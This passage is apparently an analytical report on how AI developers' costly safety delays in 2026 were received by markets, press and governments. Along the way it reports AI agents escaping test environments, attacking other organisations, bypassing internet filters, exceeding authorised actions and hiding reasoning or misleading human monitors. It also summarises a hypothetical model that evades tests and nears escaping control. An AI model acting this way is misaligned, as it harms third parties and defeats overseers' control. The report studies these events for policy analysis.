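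A precaution can be sensible even if nothing goes wrong, and GPT-2's harmlessness is weak evidence about far more capable systems. But when a developer expresses worry about every new model, outsiders learn less each time. More recent events have strengthened the developers' case. OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment before attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, and they also hacked at least one other company, according to Axios. These incidents fall far short of human extinction, but they make loss of control harder to dismiss.

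The third objection is that China would benefit. In August 2026, Sacks said of a plan to test models before release, "China's gonna win if we do this." Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the Associated Press. If every American company delayed for six weeks, they would lose between about a ninth and a quarter of that lead. If only one company delayed, the national lead would shrink by at most that company's lead over the next American one.

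Critics can call a halt surrender without thinking the developer irrational, and Amodei himself makes this objection to a complete stop. But the charge fits poorly with the reaction in Beijing. Alberto Romero reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's September proposal a "Cold War playbook".

### Who is likely to react this way?

Surveys suggest that the public is more sympathetic to slowing AI than the people who develop it are. In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters. Seventy-two per cent preferred slowing AI development and 8 per cent preferred speeding it up. Later that year, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 per cent chose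 a slower pace than the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. The difference in wording between the two questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The Pew Research Center found a similar gap when it asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in 2024 (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Fifty-one per cent of the public were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 per cent of the experts. But on regulation, 58 per cent of the public and 56 per cent of the experts worried more that the government would do too little than that it would do too much. An expert who is excited about AI may therefore still be open to a developer's warning.

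In an October 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns against such systems, so its choice of question may have influenced the answer.

All these surveys predate the incidents of 2026 and asked about AI in general. A person can want slower progress and still think it irrational for a company to destroy itself by halting. None of the surveys measured the views of legislators, who are the main audience for a halt. Still, the results suggest that legislators who mock a halting company as Luddite may disagree with their voters. That could matter more in the next Congress. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions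 are growing.

#### Experiments on messages and messengers

*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of more than 10,000 participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. So talk of extinction doesn't automatically provoke ridicule, at least among members of the public who read a few headlines. But the experiments didn't involve a company making a sacrifice.

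Research on climate change offers some evidence about what makes a messenger credible. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a statement by a fictional climate scientist, and varied how strongly he argued for a policy. His credibility suffered only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016) found that climate researchers lost credibility if they had a large carbon footprint. This supports the idea that people expect those who warn of a danger to act on the warning. Flying less is a modest sacrifice, though, and people might judge closing a company very differently.

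The most useful study is *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978), which distinguishes two reasons to distrust a speaker. A speaker with a *reporting bias* is unwilling to say what he thinks, perhaps because he wants to please his audience. A speaker with a *knowledge bias* says what he thinks, but his background has given him a distorted view of the facts.

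The researchers presented students with a speech in which a political candidate attacked a company for polluting a river. The students found him less biased and more persuasive when they were told that he had a business background or was speaking to the company's supporters. The same speech was less effective when they were told that he was an environmentalist or was speaking to environmentalists, because they could then explain it by his background or his audience.

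A costly halt addresses the suspicion of reporting bias, because the company is acting against its financial interest, but it doesn't address knowledge bias. Anthropic's founders were already worried about AI risk, so an observer would expect them to warn about it. A similar warning from Huang would be far more surprising, and probably far more persuasive, even if it cost Nvidia much less.

This application goes well beyond the experiment, in which students gave their immediate reactions to a single speech on a familiar subject. Legislators hear many speakers over months, and their advisers and lobbyists can explain away anything surprising.

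### What might make a halt look less like zealotry?

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's result suggests that a developer should seek support from people outside the AI safety community. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" in September but objected to a few companies controlling the process. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), the technology writer Rao defended slower development as a route to faster progress. An accelerationist, someone who wants technology to advance as fast as possible, is hard to dismiss as a Luddite. However, the 1978 experiment tested speakers who took unexpected positions in general, and did not test endorsements of an AI developer's halt.

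A developer could also name a specific hazard. Lotz reports that when OpenAI delayed training in September, it could point to an internal model that had got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. No such incident prompted Anthropic's delay in November. Acting before anything goes wrong may well reduce risk more, but it gives outsiders less evidence for telling foresight from groundless fear. One forum commenter thought a shutdown would help only if people could already see other visceral signs of danger. None of the experiments above tested this with a halt, and publishing technical evidence of the hazard also creates problems.

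A developer might also seem less afraid of technology if it said what would end the halt, since someone opposed to the technology itself would have no reason to set conditions for resuming. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that he wanted an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" on frontier development, which critics can easily portray as opposition to AI itself. Anthropic planned to resume in January if it was satisfied with its progress on safety, but Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfied. A test set by someone else would answer that objection and also make the halt look less like a strategy. No experiment has tested either kind of condition.

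Keeping existing products available, as in Khvostov's proposed freeze, is another untested way for a company to show that it is not against technology. Another commenter on Dickens's essay suggested putting the effort saved into making current models more reliable and harder to misuse, and presenting this as a better kind of progress. Anthropic has kept releasing products, including new versions of two models on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the delay. These continued releases make it difficult to call the company Luddite, but the Tech Trenches blogger also gave them as one reason for doubting that the delay was much of a sacrifice.

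## How have AI developers' costly safety actions been received?

Since 2019, AI developers have repeatedly delayed releases or training runs, citing safety. The best-known cases differ in what the developer gave up and how much outsiders could check.

| Case | What the developer gave up | Stated direct purpose | What outsiders could check | Press and markets | Governments soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
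| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Nine months before full release | Preventing misuse of generated text | The model, once it was public | Alarm and mockery; no shares to trade | No direct response |
| Claude (Anthropic, 2022) | A chance to launch before ChatGPT | Not speeding up the race | Almost nothing at the time | Little notice | No direct response |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Up to four months of general sales | Keeping a skilled finder of security flaws from attackers | The restriction, but not its cost | Some mockery; revenue kept growing | No federal law on releases |
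| Training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Weeks of training and an October release | Stopping agents from exceeding their authority | The attacks, but not the pauses | Coverage centred on the attacks; no shares to trade | A voluntary accord and a hotline with China |
| Pretraining delay (Anthropic, 2026) | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | An entry in a prospectus, but not the schedule | Mixed headlines; shares up 15.9 per cent in a day | Too recent for a law |

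### GPT-2 and the first Claude

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, which let it watch how people used each version before it published a larger one. It had no product on sale, so waiting lost it hardly any revenue. In August, two recent Brown University graduates announced that they had recreated the full model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. After that, withholding the original could do little to stop a determined imitator. Outsiders can rarely check a developer's warning about a model, but they could check this one because they had the full model by November and could see that it did little harm.

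CSET presents Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 as a costly signal. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up the race, and it released Claude in March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic may have lost an enormous number of customers by waiting. At the time, however, few people outside the company knew that Claude existed, and nobody knew how popular chatbots would be. A costly signal is evidence of the sender's beliefs because the sender expected the loss, so a loss that nobody expected is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed in 2022. CSET also warns that officials may misread a signal without the context to judge what an AI system can do. In this case, they would have needed that context even to notice the signal.

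### Mythos Preview

In 2026, Anthropic withheld a much more valuable model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose skill at finding security flaws could help attackers as well as defenders. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said the delay was four months when he defended the company's record in October.

Those months ran from February to June, but Anthropic didn't announce the model until April. For about the first two months, outsiders didn't know that it was withholding anything, so it probably waited either to reduce risk directly or for ordinary commercial reasons. Developers also test a new model for some time before releasing it. The restriction therefore probably cost Anthropic less than four months of sales.

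According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. If that is right, limiting the dangerous model to trusted users directly reduced risk less than Anthropic intended, because the restriction only works if nobody else can get access.

Outsiders could see the restriction but not how much it hurt Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 145 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, when most customers were still waiting for Mythos, and by only 45 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the weaker third quarter partly to unpopular versions of Claude and an impressive rival model from OpenAI, and mentions claims that demand is seasonal. Holding Mythos back may have contributed to the slowdown by giving OpenAI time to catch up. Amodei's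 claim that the delay lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead is plausible but unproven, because the figures can't show how the company would have done if it had released Mythos in February.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI halted training and a release after its own systems had attacked other organisations. KTVU reports that Hugging Face detected an intrusion in July 2026, a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training aimed at deployment, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) states that OpenAI restarted its largest planned run of this kind on 28 August. OpenAI began rolling out its flagship model,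 GPT-6 Astra, six days later, so the August pause evidently didn't delay that model.

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that OpenAI stopped the run and then announced a wider pause on training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

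OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). KTVU reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

Outsiders could check the July attack much more easily than the pauses. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the intrusion, and independent groups published investigations of it in August. But outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of when training stopped and restarted.

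The pauses were also weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believe about catastrophe. Almost any company whose system had just attacked a stranger would stop it, if only to avoid lawsuits. Suppose a sincere developer would pause after such an attack with probability 0.95 and an insincere one with probability 0.8. A legislator who initially thinks the developer is 30 per cent likely to be sincere should raise that estimate only to about 34 per cent after a pause. Shelving GPT-6.1 is better evidence, because the faults appeared in internal tests and OpenAI could have released the model without disclosing them.

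OpenAI also put off selling its shares to the public. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Yeni Şafak instead says that OpenAI first wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. Both could be true, in which case OpenAI would naturally emphasise safety because it is the more admirable reason.

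### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published the first of his two essays on 12 September, during these incidents. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes it as a reversal. Amodei argued that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause had been premature, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone. He compared studying their dangers to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He changed his mind because AI systems had begun helping to build their successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had given them. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News), he warned that within six to twelve months AI could direct a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet.

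Amodei proposed that every company give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also proposed that democratic governments and the industry jointly control the pace of development, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Ball highlights Amodei's argument that outside evaluators are needed because Anthropic still chooses what to leave out of its safety reports, even though they run to hundreds of pages. Amodei wrote that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. By the same reasoning, a company can pause without being overtaken if the pause is shorter than its lead over its competitors.

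Rivals endorsed the essay within hours. Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed at lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said in the evening that the direction was correct. These endorsements required no sacrifice, and neither did most of the essay, since the evaluators were the only step Anthropic promised to take alone.

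Even that promise has proved hard to keep in full. Mowshowitz thinks it is useful for the companies to admit evaluators, but says they aren't granting truly employee-like access because they want to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who can see only part of a company may not be able to confirm its training schedule, which would make later claims about pauses harder to check.

Tech Trenches reports that the technology analyst Ben Thompson dismissed the essay's proposal as unrealistic and mostly geared to political control of AI. Others suspected an attempt to raise share prices or capture regulators. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without ties to a company, over half of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance that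 AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. This is good evidence that nobody invented the fear to sell shares, but it doesn't show whether a particular company has given anything up because of it.

### Anthropic's training delay

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and a general power to pace the frontier. He also described a sacrifice Anthropic was already making. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the main passage, in which Amodei says the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It therefore postponed pretraining until January, and the Associated Press reports that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then.

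Anthropic has also held back some finished models. TVN24's Polish report *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI* says Amodei admitted that postponing internal and commercial launches had led to "costly delays".

#### What six weeks cost

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise revenue by 10 per cent on release, a six-week delay would cost about $780 million in sales. That is about 0.6 per cent of the $131 billion or so that Mowshowitz estimates the company had in cash and short-term investments in the middle of the year.

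The true figure could be several times higher. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 per cent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, which suggests that customers move quickly to the newest models. Anthropic also has to pay for much of its computing power even if it doesn't use it. However, it can use chips reserved for pretraining for other work, such as serving customers or improving existing models.

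The lead a developer loses by delaying is harder to estimate. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that OpenAI had been forced to slow down by about the same amount that autumn. If its closest rival is also delayed by six weeks, Anthropic loses little or none of its lead over that rival, so the delay is a weaker signal. But the delay may do more to reduce risk directly, because dangerous capabilities arrive later when both leading companies slow down, whereas a rival could cancel out a delay by only one of them.

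#### Could anybody check the schedule?

Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing". Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders could not distinguish this from a real delay. Tech Trenches similarly objects that only Anthropic's own documents record both the original plan and the change to it.

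The prospectus is more useful than the essay. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated report on the filing of 26 October, confirms the blogger's account of it and reports that the delay was meant to strengthen protection against the theft of model weights and intellectual property. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could reduce revenue and leave it behind competitors. The dates suggest that this is the delay Amodei announced. If so, Anthropic had decided on it before the original start date in November and at least five weeks before the essay.

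Risk factors filled 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on new listings, as saying that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Unlike most of these risks, though, the delay had already happened, and a company about to sell shares has little reason to invent bad news about its next product.

The law is probably a weaker check on false disclosures of this kind than it looks, because investors usually sue when a company has hidden a problem, and inventing a delay would only have made Anthropic look worse than it was. The best reason to believe the disclosure is therefore that it could have lowered the share price.

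Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have invented the delay, but it could have misstated the reason for a real one. Training runs are delayed for many reasons, including late chips and unfinished data, and a company can truthfully say it used the extra time for safety. Even the stated purpose is ambiguous, since any company would protect its model weights. Press reports of the filing mention only security as the reason for the delay, but the essay adds alignment, which is better evidence that the company is worried about losing control of its models.

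People inside the company can judge this better than outsiders. Jacob Young, also commenting on StanislavKrym's post, expected someone to blow the whistle if Anthropic used such a public statement as cover for racing ahead. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so a complete fabrication would be hard to keep secret, but most of them may not know why managers chose a particular date. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, were inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches. They may have been there when the company made its decision, but the estimate they published was of how quickly its models were improving.

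Future delays would be easier to check if developers gave an independent auditor the planned start date and the conditions for going ahead before each training run. The auditor could later compare the plan with records of the company's chip use and publish the difference without revealing trade secrets. This would show that a run started late, but it would be harder to show that the company would not have postponed it anyway.

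#### The same delay in October and November

Journalists reported the delay differently depending on what Anthropic disclosed alongside it. The prospectus also revealed that four of its models had escaped their test environments and spent between 10 and 34 hours in real computer systems. The Hindustan Times headline, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), mentioned both, and a reader could easily have concluded that the company paused training because something had gone wrong. In November, the delay appeared alongside proposals for a law, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described it as proactive, in line with Amodei's account.

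Neither version is necessarily misleading. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay. But NDTV reports that after the escapes Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that those problems had no influence on the company's decision about pretraining.

People who already worried about AI disagreed about how much credit Anthropic deserved. RogerDearnaley thought it rational for the company to ask everyone to slow down but not to stop alone. Young thought the statement was worth celebrating whatever the reasons for it. Mowshowitz agreed with much of the proposed law, but complained that Amodei had not explained why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong. According to Tech Trenches, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had by then declared that Anthropic was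 not a safe developer.

#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei called this a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. According to CBS News, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a model could pass its faults on to its successors, where they would be difficult to detect or repair. The wait is a sensible way to reduce that risk directly, because it gives people some time to find faults before the model is used in such research.

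Keeping the promise delays research only slightly if each model is only a little better at research than the last. If a new model speeds up research by 10 per cent, leaving it unused for 14 days sets research back by about 1.4 days. On the same assumption, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would set it back by 6 to 9 days. But if a new model doubled the speed of research, even the 14-day wait would set research back by two weeks, so keeping the promise delays research more as self-improvement becomes more dangerous.

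Outsiders can't easily check this promise either. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay doesn't name anyone who will check the 14 days or publish a record of how staff used the model. An embedded evaluator with access to the computing logs could check it fairly easily.

#### What the share price can show

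Anthropic is the first of these developers to have had publicly traded shares when it took a costly safety action. The shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day the essay came out, according to the Associated Press. This rise does not by itself show that investors approved of the delay, or that the delay cost the company nothing.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $111.50 at the first trade | Shares start trading after selling for $83 in the offering |
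| 25 November | $73.85 at the day's lowest | The early gains have disappeared |
| 27 November | $91.88 at the close, up about 11 per cent | An index addition approaches |
| 30 November | $106.45 at the close, up 15.9 per cent | Amodei's essay, and the last trading day before the index addition |
| 3 December | $121.04 at the close, up 8.3 per cent | Nasdaq announces that Anthropic will join another index |

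The most obvious alternative explanation for the rise in Anthropic's share price is that MSCI, a company that compiles lists of shares, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes on 1 December, and funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that the price had already risen more than 3 per cent before the market opened on 30 November. That report appeared a few minutes before Axios reported on the essay. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7 per cent that morning, which means that more than half of the day's gain came later, as the funds' deadline approached.

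Analysts also disagreed about whether the essay was good or bad news. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), a Chinese market report, said the essay had eased some investors' worries about how Anthropic develops its models, but also mentioned the company's MSCI inclusion, new recommendations from banks and bargain hunting after the earlier fall. MarketBeat's automated summary in *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* counted the delay as negative news.

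Investors had known about a delay since October. The essay added the exact months, the possibility of an extension and the 14-day wait, so the price on 30 November could reflect only investors' views of those details and of the proposed law.

Any effect of the delay on Anthropic's share price would be hard to see. When the shares reached about $115 on the first day, the company was worth roughly $2 trillion, so at $91.88 it was worth about $1.6 trillion. Even if the delay cost Anthropic all its revenue for six weeks, about $7.8 billion, that would be only 0.5 per cent of its value. In the two weeks after the listing, the price often moved by more than ten times that much in a single day. Investors who expected the delay to make Anthropic lose its lead permanently might have reacted more strongly, but the rise on 30 November is no reason to think that investors had considered that possibility.

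### What governments did

The most visible American response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). Amodei says it recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators in his September essay. The United States also agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI by the end of November, and Lotz notes that the states had led regulation until then.

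The order of events rules out some explanations for the accord. Anthropic told investors about its training delay almost a month after the accord and announced it two months after, so the delay can't have caused the accord. No federal law had passed when the restricted release of Mythos ended in June. News that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 came out only a day before the signing, when the companies and the White House had presumably already agreed on most of the text.

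Amodei's September essay is a better candidate, because it appeared 17 days before the accord and included one of the same ideas. But politicians had many other reasons to act. KTVU lists attacks on other organisations by AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that came to light between July and September. Google disclosed its cases in the week after the essay. An official who read about those attacks could decide that AI needed more oversight without knowing that any developer had given something up.

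The attacks may also make the developers' sacrifices look more influential than they were. OpenAI paused training because its agents had broken into other people's systems, and those break-ins also alarmed politicians. A government response could therefore come soon after a pause even if the pause had no effect on the government.

The midterms were also 51 days away when Berkowitz reported, on 13 September, that legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and that they saw a political advantage in cracking down. Data centres had also become unpopular. These pressures would have existed without the essay, although the agreement of four rival companies probably made a response look more urgent.

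In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. Legislators who took that estimate seriously already had a reason to want a speed limit when Amodei proposed one. Anthropic's delay of a training run might have made his proposal more credible to them, but it would be hard to separate the effect of the delay from that of METR's estimate.

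Anthropic was also lobbying in private for the draft bill that leaked in October. If Congress passes a similar bill, the company's meetings with legislators and their staff may explain its passage better than the six-week pause in pretraining. The pause could still have helped by making those legislators more willing to listen, but nobody outside the meetings would know whether it had.

By early December, the training delay had been widely known for only a few days, too little time for a legislature to respond. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei hadn't named a bill, sponsor or committee for his speed limit. The newly elected Congress will meet in January, when Anthropic plans to resume pretraining. If Congress passes a law soon afterwards, supporters of costly signals could credit the delay, but a change in the balance of power may be enough to explain the law.

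A critic who says in advance what would change his mind can provide better evidence of a signalling effect. On the day of the September essay, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic has now partly met that challenge. Sacks could fairly reply that a six-week delay is too short, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company won't pace the frontier alone more broadly. But if Sacks, or an official who shared his suspicion, dropped it and gave the delay as the reason, that would be much stronger evidence than the date of a new law.

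## Must a developer show evidence of danger as well as pay a price?

Sacks's challenge was a test of sincerity. A developer could pass it by slowing down for a year and still leave outsiders unsure what danger it feared. Members of the online forum LessWrong had argued about this problem while discussing a piece of fiction, eight months before Anthropic announced its delay.

### A fictional pause

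On 1 April 2026, a forum member called Ruby published *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a short story written as a news report. Ruby invented the pause and everyone's reactions to it.

In the story, Anthropic stops training new models for an unspecified time but continues to sell its existing ones. It says only that its safety techniques are not yet adequate for models this capable. One anonymous source says the newest model followed its guidelines only on the surface, and another says weaker models could no longer monitor it. Within days, AI-related companies lose more than $800 billion in market value, eight more members of Congress back a bill to halt data centre construction, and five governments call for emergency negotiations. A business professor suspects regulatory capture, and some of Anthropic's staff apply for jobs at its rivals.

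Ruby wanted to answer people who say that pausing alone is foolish because worse developers would carry on. In the story, those developers do carry on, so almost all the benefit of pausing comes from signalling. The story made Ruby's expectations specific enough for others to criticise, though it can't show how real governments would react.

In the leading reply, the writer thought the story lacked the most important thing, evidence. On this view, a pause makes the world safer by convincing others that there is something to fear, which a display of moral seriousness doesn't do. If news reports describe the reason for the pause as a mystery, the company has failed. The writer thought Anthropic would know this. In 2023 the company had said that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, it was essential to develop "compelling evidence" of it. Amodei had also written that much stronger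 action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

The reply is more persuasive about sceptical legislators than about rivals who already share the fear and mainly need to know that someone else will stop. The writer also gave no weight to any repairs the company might make during the pause.

Ruby conceded that Anthropic probably wouldn't pause in this way, and that the governments' joint statement came implausibly fast. Ruby put the chance of adequate laws below 50 per cent even if the world made serious efforts to legislate. Ruby also doubted that Anthropic would publish much evidence, because many conversations with its employees had ended with them saying they couldn't talk about something.

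### Kwa's alternative

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, replied that nobody can predict the reaction to a pause without specifying the evidence that comes with it. He said that if Anthropic paused as it does in the story, he would think the decision irrational. A sceptical official would probably be no kinder than Kwa, who already takes the risk seriously. Kwa then outlined a pause that he thought could work.

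In his version, Anthropic has relied on three arguments for the safety of its models: that they can't cause a catastrophe, that they aren't inclined to, and that staff can monitor and control them. All three fail for an imaginary model called Agent-2.5, which finds endless security flaws in the company's own code, has coherent goals that conflict with its developer's, and reasons in a form that people can't read. Anthropic has a two-month lead, and its policy requires it to delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it has used up the lead.

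The company first tries to fix the model. It uses three older models to watch each copy of the new one, which quadruples the running cost but is still better than having nothing to sell. It also trains the model against the bad goals it has found, repeats part of the training with different data, and removes material on hacking. None of these measures clearly works, and some results are inconclusive because the model can recognise a test and may be hiding subtler goals. After three weeks, 40 per cent of the company is working on the problem. Kwa guesses that the delay costs Anthropic $2 billion of its value each day, or about $42 billion over the three weeks.

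With a month of lead left, Amodei decides to stop indefinitely and announce it. Anthropic has learned through back channels that other companies are seeing worrying behaviour in their own models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reviews the evidence with METR. Anthropic then briefs its rivals through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and tells them that it knows of no technique that can fix or even measure the problem. Demonstrations show that the model is one step from permanently escaping human control. Amodei testifies to Congress alongside someone from the institute, and ideally Altman, with a draft policy that would make every company pause. A week later he makes the case to the United Nations.

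| Step | Misreading it answers | What a critic could still say |
|---|---|---|
| Failed internal fixes | The leaders are Luddites who never wanted the technology to work | Nobody outside saw the attempts |
| Outside review | The company exaggerated the danger for publicity | The reviewers already worried about AI |
| Briefing of rivals | The company halted because its own business or engineering was failing | Rivals would also welcome a rest from the race |
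| Demonstrations | The fear comes from a creed | The company chose its most frightening result |
| Testimony with a draft policy | The company wants to freeze its lead | The company wrote the rules to suit itself |

Briefing rivals may be the most valuable step. A competitor would normally want customers to think the fault was Anthropic's alone, so its admission that its own models behave the same way would be surprising and therefore persuasive. Altman's presence at the hearing would help for a similar reason, since a company in second place has little to gain from a rule that keeps it there. Without him, the draft policy could easily worsen suspicion of regulatory capture.

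In Kwa's scenario, Anthropic has two-fifths of its staff trying to repair a model it can't sell. It could still look like a failing business, and no step in the sequence shows that its finances are sound.

The sequence also depends on Anthropic happening to learn what its rivals have seen. One commenter found Kwa's version surprisingly positive but more plausible than Ruby's, and suggested a more reliable method. Each chief executive could privately press a button to say they were not worried enough to pause alone but would discuss a joint pause. The system would put them in touch only if at least two had pressed it. Executives who would stop if others did could then find each other without first looking weak to everyone else.

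Something like the story's anonymous leaks really happened on 24 November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who feared that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year, and Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees.

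These politicians reacted to the warning even though neither company had given anything up for it. But Casar wanted witnesses whom people could question, so his demand also fits the leading reply to Ruby. Anthropic announced its training delay six days after the report and did not connect the delay to any incident, so it did not answer his demand.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

The writer of the leading reply thought that what happened to OpenAI's board should have taught everyone to produce a "smoking gun". On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman and said he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. When the Associated Press (2023) asked what the lack of candour was about, a company spokesperson did not immediately respond.

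Outsiders came up with their own explanations. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) called the dismissal a seizure of power in its headline. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reports that some people speculated that Altman had done something nefarious, while others thought the board was worried about AI safety. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, even Emmett Shear, the board's choice of interim chief executive, threatened to resign unless he saw evidence of wrongdoing. Employees revolted, and Altman returned within a week.

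A later review did not settle why the board dismissed Altman. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the review, conducted by the law firm WilmerHale. The review found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that the decision to dismiss him "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. Two months later, the new board was still disputing former members' claims that safety concerns had made the dismissal necessary, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). Fortune (2025) still linked the dismissal to concerns about Altman's communication on safety.

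The episode is weak evidence about halts, because the board did not stop any training, withhold a model, or say that AI was dangerous. If WilmerHale was right, the board had no evidence of danger to publish. The review also found that the directors expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee the turmoil, so they were not knowingly making a large sacrifice to send a message. The episode does show how quickly people will guess at what an explanation leaves out, and how little time a board may have before staff and investors force it to reverse a decision.

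A company that halted for safety would at least say so. The safest lesson from the OpenAI case is that anyone taking a drastic step should have a full explanation ready the same day.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

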